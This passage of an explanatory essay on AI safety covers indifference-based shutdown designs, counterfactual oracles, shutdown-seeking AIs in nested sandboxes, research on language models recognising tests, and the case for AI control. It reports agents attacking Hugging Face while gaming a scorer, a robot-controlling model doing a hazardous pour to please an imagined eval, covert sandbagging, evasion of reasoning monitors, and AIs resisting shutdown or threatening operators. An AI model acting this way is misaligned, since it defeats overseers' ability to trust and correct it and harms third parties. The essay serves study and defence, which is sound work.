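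Another commenter thought that indifference to death would lead to strange behaviour. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 99% chance of losing 1 unit of value and a 1% chance of winning 99, so its average value is zero. An AI that didn't mind dying could arrange to die whenever it lost. It would then have won in every world where it survived, so it might value the worlds where it died as highly as winning. Armstrong replied that the rule compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement, so an AI that has lost the lottery has lost whether or not the explosives go off. The commenter accepted this.

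A more damaging criticism was that the person with the detonator is rarely the only threat to the AI. The people running the power station could cut its power, or there might be a second switch that it didn't know about. An AI indifferent only to the explosives would still have a reason to avoid alarming anyone, so it might seem cooperative until it was strong enough to survive everything else people could do to it. Armstrong conceded that indifference to the explosives might then make "little difference - but maybe some". For instance, the AI might disable the other safeguards first, giving people time to use the explosives.

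Designers could try to make the AI indifferent to every form of shutdown, but they would have to list them all. They would still need an alarm, because someone has to notice the defection before pressing the detonator. An indifferent AI would have no special reason to disable the explosives, but it would have no reason to protect them either, so it might cut the detonator's cable simply because the cable is in the way.

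The rule may also be hard to apply. One commenter doubted that an advanced AI would have a separate piece of code containing its values. Armstrong replied that designers need to know much less about the values to apply the rule than to predict what the AI will do with them. This is a fair reply for an AI with an explicit utility function, but it helps little with a neural network, because nobody can yet identify which numbers in the network the rule should change.

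An AI that redesigns itself might also lose its indifference. Armstrong expected it to keep the rule in most cases, because an indifferent AI has no obvious reason to give the rule up. But someone else could give it a reason, for example by threatening to destroy every AI that had the rule. The AI could also keep the rule but undermine its purpose by placing a higher value on defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

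The same approach might make an AI easier to correct after an alarm. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may have a reason to manipulate the learning process, because it judges possible future values by its present ones. If a factory robot has the goal of making chairs but will switch to tables when its owner says so, it can make more chairs by influencing what the owner says. The paper describes an indifferent agent that avoids this conflict. Programmers who find a fault after a tripwire goes off would have a similar problem if the AI tried to keep its faulty goals.

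### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read

In the online discussion, Armstrong also suggested making an oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers by giving each one a tiny chance of being erased before anyone sees it. The *counterfactual oracle* that he and O'Rourke described in 2017 develops this idea and combines it with random checking.

After the oracle answers, a random event determines what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic judge later scores it against what happened in the world and rewards the oracle accordingly. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains no reward by writing one that persuades its keepers to release it.

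The scoring rule has to give the oracle its highest expected score when it answers honestly. A common choice is −(F − o)², where F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. Under this rule, the oracle does best by reporting its expected value of F. Since only unread answers are scored, this is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

What happens when nobody reads a prediction can be very different from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a fixed profit. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, as investors and customers reacted to the news. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell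 to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

The difference is useful for some purposes. If an oracle predicts 10,000 deaths from an epidemic and people respond by vaccinating everyone, the prediction turns out wrong, but it still gave them the information they needed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke meant the method to work on an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, even if at least one of its possible answers would get it released. But they also assumed that the oracle could not manipulate the automatic judge. A superintelligence that could corrupt the judge, through its answer or through the data feed that reports the true figure, would have a reason to do so in exactly the cases where nobody read the answer.

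The keepers can ask only questions whose answers a machine can score. They can ask whether a medical treatment will work, but they must actually test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. They also mustn't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens after people read the second oracle's answer, which could be manipulative.

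### An AI that wants to be shut down

A counterfactual oracle is limited to answering questions. For more general systems, Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposed removing the motive for evasion by making being shut down their main goal. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had discussed a similar idea, as had Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter.

The proposal is to give an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI with almost any other goal has a reason to stay switched on, since, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Its makers also give it a second goal, to be helpful if it can't get itself shut down. An AI too weak to reach the off switch therefore does the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous reaches the switch and turns itself off.

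Conitzer's design has two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, so that any ability that would worry them gives the AI a quick way out of it. For example, if they fear that the AI will learn to manipulate people, they can let it out of the inner sandbox if it solves a set of puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person.

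The designers create a public website to guard against internet access, and they tell the AI its address. A single visit to the site shuts the AI down. As soon as the AI can reach the web, or persuade somebody to visit the site for it, it can get the shutdown it wants most.

The website is much like Bostrom's fake Ethernet port, except that the AI knows exactly what the website does. Conitzer calls the proposal "a type of tripwire" that the AI wants to succeed. An AI usually has reason to sandbag if showing high ability would set off an alarm it wants to avoid, but this AI benefits from using its ability at once. Greater intelligence makes it better at setting off the alarm, so the objection that a superintelligence would see through the trap no longer applies, provided that the AI really has this goal.

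Conitzer raised many objections to his own proposal. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first build other powerful AIs to make sure that it stayed off, or delay while it made the world more favourable to its plan. Designers can tell it to shut down quickly, gracefully and with as little effect on the world as possible, but they would have to define these vague instructions precisely. The AI might also threaten its operators into shutting it down, if that were easier than solving the puzzles.

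Making the goal more precise creates new problems. If the AI's only goal is to press the switch, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, then gather resources so that it can keep pressing it. An AI whose only goal is to be off may ignore the switch and find a more destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggested giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down by pressing the switch.

Training may not produce this goal. A language model's instructions are only one influence on its behaviour. If its earlier training taught it to complete every task it was given, it might postpone the shutdown until it had achieved its second goal as well as possible, perhaps making major changes to the world along the way. Or it might appear to have the right goal in every test and pursue a different one elsewhere. The old problem would then return, because the AI would not want to set off the trap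 and would know exactly where it was.

Even an AI with the right goal could reason its way to a surprising plan. Conitzer considered an AI that expects many similar AIs to be in the same position. Under some theories of rational choice, it should help them shut down before pressing its own switch, because its helping them is evidence that they would help it. Designers might prevent this by specifying that the AI must shut down without help from other AIs, but they could easily overlook the possibility.

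A more ordinary danger is that the AI might stay in the inner sandbox until people had come to depend on it, then find the way out and stop working. Going back to an older model might not help, because if the AI escaped thanks to a widely publicised discovery, the older model could use the discovery too. Conitzer therefore recommended puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

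He also set out what would have to be true for the scheme to prevent any dangerous AI from being created:

1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there is a weaker combination that is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will build and fully test an AI between those two levels before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI will immediately get out and press the switch.
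4. The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four hold, developers never reach the dangerous level, because an earlier AI shuts itself down first and they stop. Conitzer called the assumptions rather strong. Suppose an AI needs a score of 60 to get out of the inner sandbox and becomes dangerous at 100. A developer whose models score 50, then 75, then 110 gets a warning from the second model, but one who goes straight from 50 to 110 gets no warning and has to hope that the dangerous model presses the switch before doing anything else.

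The fourth assumption is about how people would respond to the shutdowns, and it is the one Conitzer doubted most openly. A company whose AI keeps shutting itself down has a product that doesn't work. Its engineers could study each shutdown until they understood it, or they could make the inner sandbox a little stronger and try again. If they kept strengthening the sandbox, the AI would eventually fail to get out and go back to its useful second goal, even if it had become able to manipulate the people it was working for.

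## Whether present AI systems recognise tests

Several replies to the see-through objection get weaker as an AI gets better at telling a trap from a real opportunity. Early writers could only guess how good an AI would be at this, but researchers can now measure something close to it in language models. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, or its tendency to say or act as if it is.

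In an early example from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated partway through a retrieval task that a piece of text might be there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". This remark doesn't show how often the model would be right if asked whether it was being tested, or whether it did the task any differently. Researchers have studied these questions separately, and a higher result on one doesn't always come with a higher result on the other.

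### Asking a model whether it was in a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

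Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 new transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. The scores aren't directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts and questions were different.

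If the scores for tests and real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.89 means that the model could sort about 81% of conversations correctly when the two kinds are equally common. The limit that Santos-Grueiro proved would allow it to misbehave up to about 60 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. But in practice tests are rare. If only one conversation in a thousand were a test, the same model would wrongly suspect about 19% of the real ones, so a model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would also behave well in about a fifth of its real work. Fewer than one in 200 of its suspicions would be correct.

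Whether a model appears to recognise a test also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues tried twenty questions and found that a set that worked well for one model could work badly for another. For example, when they asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks built on realistic programming and office tasks, it almost never answered that they were tests. It nearly always did when they asked where the same transcripts came from.

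Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests may also come from recognising writing styles. All the models that Li and colleagues compared judged real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. The identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, when it should have explained none.

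The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to find out which features of a test let a model recognise it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, summarised the tasks in records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. They then simulated the same tasks, with another model playing the user and the computer. Because the real and simulated sessions involved the same tasks, a model could tell them apart only by flaws in the simulation.

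When Souly and colleagues showed Claude models one real transcript and one simulated transcript, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The real transcripts all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in style could have affected the result.

The models did much better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Souly and colleagues found frequent references in the models' explanations to how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. The simulation was no worse than before, but ordinary users rarely ask for help with changing an AI's values. This is a weak form of the third step of the see-through objection, since the model recognises the kind of situation in which people would set a trap, even though it finds no fault in the trap itself. A more realistic simulation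 won't fix that, although a model that suspects every such task may also pass up real opportunities for sabotage.

### What models mention without being asked

Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes remark that they may be in a test. In AISI's sabotage scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first and in 12.7% when it didn't. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. The models often mentioned the possibility only in passing, then treated the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned tests, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning.

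Rates are much lower on less dramatic material. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which looked for models that exploit flaws in their tasks, found visible mentions extremely rare, although many models revealed only part of their reasoning.

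Training can change these rates a great deal. Anthropic reported that mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Sonnet 4.5. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a large rise during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that this training was meant to improve capability and included nothing meant to stop the model from scheming. It also describes work by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. Mentions were negligible after the model learned to predict text, rose when it learned from example answers, fell when it learned from comparisons between answers, and rose again under reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

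Nobody has to teach a model to look for tests. If it is rewarded for passing thousands of graded exercises, it may learn that thinking about graders helps. Looking for tests may not be a sign of scheming, either, since a model that tries hard to give people what they expect has to work out what they expect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) altered the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model, and found that strengthening features related to flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did.

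A falling rate of mentions is not a sign that models recognise fewer tests. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

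The ability to recognise tests had more than tripled, but a count of the mentions alone would have suggested that awareness had fallen by almost four fifths.

The newer model may have been hiding what it knew, but there are more ordinary explanations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that later models would get better at spotting tests and mention them less, partly because it would be too obvious that they were being tested for them to need to work it out. Training might also have discouraged the model from mentioning tests without affecting its ability to recognise them. The figures can't show which of these explanations apply.

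Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, don't show a steady trend in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It described Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on these tests, Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

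### Whether the belief changes what a model does

A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual doesn't spoil the test. The simplest way to look for a change in behaviour is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. This doesn't establish that suspicion caused the caution, because an especially blatant hazard might make a model suspicious and also make it refuse.

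Researchers therefore try to change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested, which they can do by telling it. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a note saying that the model was under evaluation. The bias fell for almost every model. It dropped nearly to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed direction for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that models can behave better when they think they are being watched. It is weaker evidence about unannounced tests, since a model may take the note as a hint to be careful.

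Another method is to insert the thought of being tested into the model's written reasoning. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, did this with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and 52 harmful requests. For each request they took a piece of reasoning that didn't mention testing, replaced one sentence with a remark such as "the user is testing me", and let the model continue fifty times.

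The effect depended on the test's suggested purpose. The model's compliance rate differed by 21.9 percentage points between a remark about its ability to follow complex instructions and one about its ability to refuse. According to the abstract and discussion, suggesting a capability test makes the model more compliant, but one passage in the results states the opposite, so the size of the gap is more reliable than its direction.

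The model's spontaneous remarks are consistent with the abstract. Across thousands of unaltered runs on similar requests, it refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its remarks suggested the user was testing its capabilities, and 79.8% when they suggested the user was testing its safety. An overseer who sets a honeypot may therefore need to know what the model thinks the right answer is, as well as whether it recognises the test.

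Other experiments disagree about how much such remarks affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares two of them. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted and compared the remarks in open models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks made Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model, refuse more often. The two studies used different models and tests, and averaging over several kinds of suspicion could also hide opposing effects.

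A third method, called *steering*, changes the model's internal activity directly. Researchers find a pattern in that activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then add or subtract it while the model works. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used steering to make it act as if it were in real use even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with the pattern for "refuse this". If so, subtracting the test pattern would make the model less cautious even if its beliefs about tests had no effect on its caution.

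Models may not need to recognise a particular test to behave differently in it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which Deckenbach and colleagues taught models how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were being evaluated.

In May 2026 Anthropic described "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but said the effects on the model's behaviour seemed modest.

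Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, or at least less honestly. Li and colleagues mention a case in which Opus 4.6 exploited its knowledge that a hard web-search task came from a benchmark. The score barely changed, falling from 83.97% to 83.73% after Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong. Still, spotting the test made the model's misbehaviour more visible, which is the opposite of what the see-through objection leads one to expect.

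### When agents know they are in a test and misbehave anyway

The same thing happened on a far larger scale in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym when about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

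These agents were certain that they were being tested. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for some way to pass. They were convinced that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they went to great lengths because of this. OpenAI had never set up such a check. So an AI can be certain that it is being tested and still be wrong about what the test measures.

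An AI might also make the opposite error and take the real world for a simulation, doing real damage while believing that nothing was at stake. METR gives a different explanation for an attack on a real company during an exercise, though this error would be a natural one. It says the agents realised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, and joined in because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they were inclined to help their fellow agents.

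The reasoning behind such an error does occur, though. In one episode of *SayDo*, a model controlling a robot decided that it was in "a simulated eval" and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. But it reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. It was right that it was in a simulation, but a model that reasoned this way with real equipment would have carried out a hazardous task.

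OpenAI has since used a honeypot of the kind Bostrom had in mind. According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and left a second, illegitimate answer within the model's reach. Astra never took it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so most of the time. However, in about half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, which makes its clean record less reassuring. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

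UK AISI reported a less flattering result from a different test later that month. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is alarming if Astra believed the simulations were real. If it recognised them as tests, it may have thought the attacks were harmless, and the result could overstate what it would do outside a test. But that would also mean Astra doesn't always behave perfectly when it suspects a test.

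### Reading a model's reasoning

Bostrom hoped that a content tripwire would catch an AI when it first thought of hiding something. The closest tool in use today is a monitor that reads a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before and between its actions. OpenAI runs such monitors on all internal use of Astra and includes the written reasoning in what they check.

The monitors have become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

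OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. They show that Astra can evade them, but provide little evidence about whether it would try without being told. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that the tests revealed no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that has to work through a long problem in writing must leave some trace of its reasoning.

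However, the AI newsletter Transformer quoted OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was very worried that Astra was doing this on safety-related tasks it disliked. This is one employee's suspicion, and OpenAI's other results suggest otherwise. But if he were right, those results would be less trustworthy, because some of them come from Astra's performance on the same tasks.

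Outsiders are less able than OpenAI to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Several companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none at all, and *Value Leakage* warns that summaries may leave out remarks about tests.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond its written reasoning. The obvious candidate is the model's internal activity, which it can't edit as easily. Donnelly and colleagues tested how well internal activity shows whether a model believes it's in a test. They needed another way to know what the model believed, but asking it may give it the idea. So they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They could then check what they found in its internal activity against the symbol.

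Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for reading the model's activity before the symbol appeared. None reliably identified the relevant runs. The methods had been built on the original model, without information about what the symbol meant, as they would have to be for a model that had learned to hide its suspicions. The researchers still considered this an easy case, because the model was reacting to conspicuous clues.

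The clues were indeed conspicuous. The model marked as tests 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. It marked 14.8% of ordinary conversations from a public collection, a higher rate than for the safety test. When the prompt announced an evaluation, it marked 94.3% of the HarmBench requests. The model could identify these requests as tests when told about an evaluation, but otherwise had trouble recognising a test that didn't look like an exam.

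### From these models to a superintelligence

The see-through objection looks strong if models get steadily better at recognising tests as their ability grows, and there is some evidence that they do. Li and colleagues found that newer models did better, and they cite Chaudhary and colleagues, who found that the internal signal of evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size across four families of open models.

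But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that, across 37 open models in seven families, training to follow instructions affected how well models detected tests, while size didn't. The models' answers mostly tracked the format of a benchmark. The two results on size may be compatible, since a larger model could carry a clearer internal signal without using it when it answers. If models recognise tests mainly by their format, overseers can respond by making tests more realistic, as AISI did with its simulated programming sessions.

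These results don't show how well a superintelligence would recognise tests. Recognising a well-made trap is very different from recognising a sloppy exam. AISI fooled the models of 2025 with ordinary programming tasks, but a far more capable mind might notice clues in the same transcripts that those models missed. The clues that matter most for such a mind are the ones people can't see, so researchers can't deliberately include them in a study. The classification studies also didn't give models a real chance to escape, so they couldn't test whether a model would recognise an opportunity that its overseers had never thought of.

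The method also becomes less useful as models get better. Li and colleagues treat a direct question as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. A model might deliberately score badly to keep its overseers trusting their traps, and its results would look much like those of a model that had noticed nothing. Li and colleagues say that neither their study nor earlier ones tested the assumption of honesty.

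## The later reply that limits the aim to moderately superhuman systems

Some writers accept that a mind far beyond our own would see through any trap, but deny that this objection applies to the first AI systems able to cause a disaster. They expect those systems to be *moderately superhuman*, meaning better than people at many important tasks, but not so far ahead that people and weaker tools can't check or limit them. If overseers never have to rely on trapping a superintelligence, they don't need to know how well it would recognise a trap.

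This definition makes part of the reply true automatically, since a system that nobody can check isn't moderately superhuman. The real disagreement is whether developers will have moderately superhuman systems for long enough to get something valuable from them before building one that doesn't fit the definition.

### Early versions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already set this limit in 2012, when they recommended honeypots only for an oracle's early development. They also suggested that once people had good reason to think a limited superintelligence was safe, it could set subtler traps for its successor than people could.

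Repeating this would create a chain in which each system helps people test the next. The trap-setter would never be much less capable than the system it was testing, but errors would accumulate. If each system has a 95% chance of being safe, given that the one before it was, the chance that ten in a row are safe is about 60%. The chain also needs a first system that can design better traps than people can and that people can trust without using those traps to test it.

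Bostrom treated tripwires as a temporary safeguard. According to Shortform's *How to Control AI*, a summary of his book, he thought that every control measure other than giving an AI good motives would eventually fail. But a tripwire that works only on immature systems could prevent a disaster while the designers work on getting those motives right.

Eric Drexler turned the idea of a temporary safeguard into a research programme. Around 1990, he outlined some strategies for managing untrustworthy AI to his adviser, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who told him to write them up. Drexler (2015) published some of the ideas in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* under the heading "transitional AI safety".

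Drexler deliberately started from a bad situation in which AIs can rapidly improve AIs, nobody understands what is inside them, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them, and nobody has a full solution to the dangers. He argued that transitional measures could still give researchers more time and let them experiment with real systems. Perhaps most importantly, people might be able to use superintelligent problem-solvers to work out how to manage superintelligence.

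His method limits what an AI knows rather than how intelligent it is. Developers would ask an AI to write the smallest program (the one with the minimum description length, or MDL) that could still learn anything a general intelligence can learn. Such a program would have no room for facts that it could easily learn later. It would lose its vocabulary, for instance, and couldn't work it out again, because logic and mathematics don't reveal whether its makers speak English or Chinese. It would also tend to lose any plans for the outside world, since these depend on specific facts that a general learner doesn't need.

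Developers would then teach each copy of this program one narrow subject, such as hypersonic aircraft design. They could restore a copy to its original state after each task so that it didn't accumulate information. Such a specialist might be superintelligent at its subject without knowing that people exist, so it would be unlikely to infer that they set traps.

Drexler acknowledged that it is sometimes very hard to judge what an AI could infer from what it has been taught, and that developers might combine safe specialists into a dangerous whole. He also assumed that AIs would become able to improve other AIs before they became dangerous agents, or that developers could restart from a harmless saved version. In either case, the AI doing the distilling would have no reason to sabotage the process.

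Drexler's method of keeping an AI ignorant of people was never possible for the language models of the 2020s, so his transitional aim has lasted better.

### The argument for AI control

From 2023 researchers developed this aim into a field called *AI control*. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* that companies should make sure their models can't cause an unacceptable disaster even if the models try to. It said companies should assume that a model may be hostile, knows roughly what safeguards it faces and will try to get around them.

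In this scheme, alignment means making sure a model isn't hostile, and control means making sure a hostile model wouldn't succeed. A hostile model can cause a disaster only if both fail. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of being hostile, and a hostile model would have a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk of disaster is 2%.

Redwood Research compares this to how companies protect themselves from spies. A company can't be sure that none of its employees is a spy, so it limits the harm any one of them could do.

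The approach avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting an AI that leaves every honeypot alone. To establish control, overseers only have to find out what the AI is *able* to do. A red team, people who play the attacker, looks for ways the model could cause a disaster and trains the model to carry out those attacks. If the attacks fail even then, a hostile model acting alone would probably fail too.

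Tripwires fit this argument because Redwood Research counts catching a model attempting subversion as a success. It expects that developers who have caught one will be much more willing to shut it down until they have a credible solution. The safeguards therefore have to work only until the first clear attempt, which is far less demanding than containing a superintelligence forever. However, the impatient managers Bostrom describes might still switch the model back on.

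Redwood Research doesn't expect the tests to be very accurate. If they indicate that a hostile model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood thinks the real figure is probably between 5% and 20%. If there is a 20% chance that the model is hostile, the overall risk is then 1% to 4%. This is much better than having no safeguards, but still alarming if the catastrophe is an AI takeover.

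### Why such a range might exist

Redwood Research uses three thresholds for AI capability. An AI is *very dangerous* if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. It is *transformatively useful* if it could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by making research many times faster. It is *uncontrollable* if it is so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging the tests that nobody can feasibly control it. Redwood's central claim is that developers will build AIs that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build uncontrollable ones.

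The first two thresholds are probably close together. An AI that can speed up safety research needs broad knowledge, an understanding of its own situation, and the ability to write software and make complicated plans. It could use the same abilities to escape and gain power. Developers therefore can't expect an AI that is too weak to be a threat to do this work.

People may be able to get the work they need from an AI they can still control, because AIs are better at some things than others. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, played a move that people hadn't expected, but its skill at Go didn't help it escape human control. Redwood Research worries mainly about extreme ability in hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or arguments. It considers an ability extreme if a team of people couldn't do or understand what the AI did, even with good tools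 and several months to try.

It gives several reasons to doubt that the first transformatively useful AIs will be so extreme. If one were that far ahead of people at everything, a weaker AI would probably have been transformatively useful already. Developers also don't need to train these AIs specially in the dangerous skills. Language models' strengths and weaknesses have so far roughly resembled those of people, at least on broad tasks such as programming and writing essays, though Redwood Research admits that this is based on very few examples.

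Hacking looks like the weakest case. Programming is one of the jobs developers most want AIs to do, and a model that gets good at finding faults in software has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could already break into a real company's systems, but it didn't show that they were uncontrollable. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack.

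Overseers also have advantages that don't depend on being more intelligent than the AI. For example, they can practise by giving a model the same input a thousand times, changing one detail to see what happens, then improving their safeguards and trying again. Redwood Research contrasts this with the position of Coinbase, which holds cryptocurrency for its customers. A thief who fails to rob Coinbase can try again from a different internet address, while a model that fails may never get another chance.

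Overseers also control what the model sees. It may not know what day it is, because they can show it a request from months ago and check its answer with safeguards that didn't exist when the request was made. It may not know which other models would help it, or how training has changed it since its last mistake. An opportunity to escape that looks excellent is probably one of the overseers' decoys.

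Access to the inside of the model is a more limited advantage. Developers can copy a model, retrain it and read whatever reasoning it writes down. But Redwood Research advises against relying on methods that interpret a model's internal activity, since nobody can be confident that these methods would work on a hostile model. It trusts written reasoning more, because it assumes that models have to work through hard problems in words. That assumption has become less safe. OpenAI found in 2026 that its model Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when told to, and a future model might do most of its planning in a form that people can't read.

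Finally, overseers can get help from weaker models. In Redwood Research's scheme, a model that isn't capable enough to be scheming checks a stronger model's work and refers anything suspicious to people. Redwood Research gave GPT-4, released in 2023, as an example of such a checker. The gap between GPT-4 and the strongest models grows as those models improve, and Redwood Research accepts that control fails when the gap is too big. Overseers can close the gap by using a newer model as the checker, but then they have to show that it isn't scheming either.

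### What the time is for

Keeping a dangerous AI under control achieves little if developers then build an uncontrollable one. They have to use the time they gain to make the next step safer.

In an example from Redwood Research, the research needed to make all existing work obsolete would take 30 years at today's pace, and developers need three months to set up their safeguards. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would finish in a year, or 15 months in total with the setup. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times would finish in under four days, but the developers would still need the three months. By using the more powerful AI, they would save only about a year and might take on far more risk.

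Redwood Research thinks a company moving as fast as it can might have only six months or a year between its first transformatively useful AI and its first uncontrollable one. If setup takes three months and research then runs at 30 times the normal speed, as in the example, six months leaves time for seven and a half years' worth of research, and a year leaves time for 22 and a half. Neither is enough for the 30 years in the example, so the plan depends on people choosing to slow down.

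Redwood Research hopes that the leading companies will be one to three years ahead of anyone reckless, and that they will use this lead to delay building anything uncontrollable. Controlled AIs might help with the delay by making it easier to monitor agreements between countries or to demonstrate the risks. Redwood thinks the world could wait decades for a wildly superintelligent system while transformatively useful AIs solved many of its problems.

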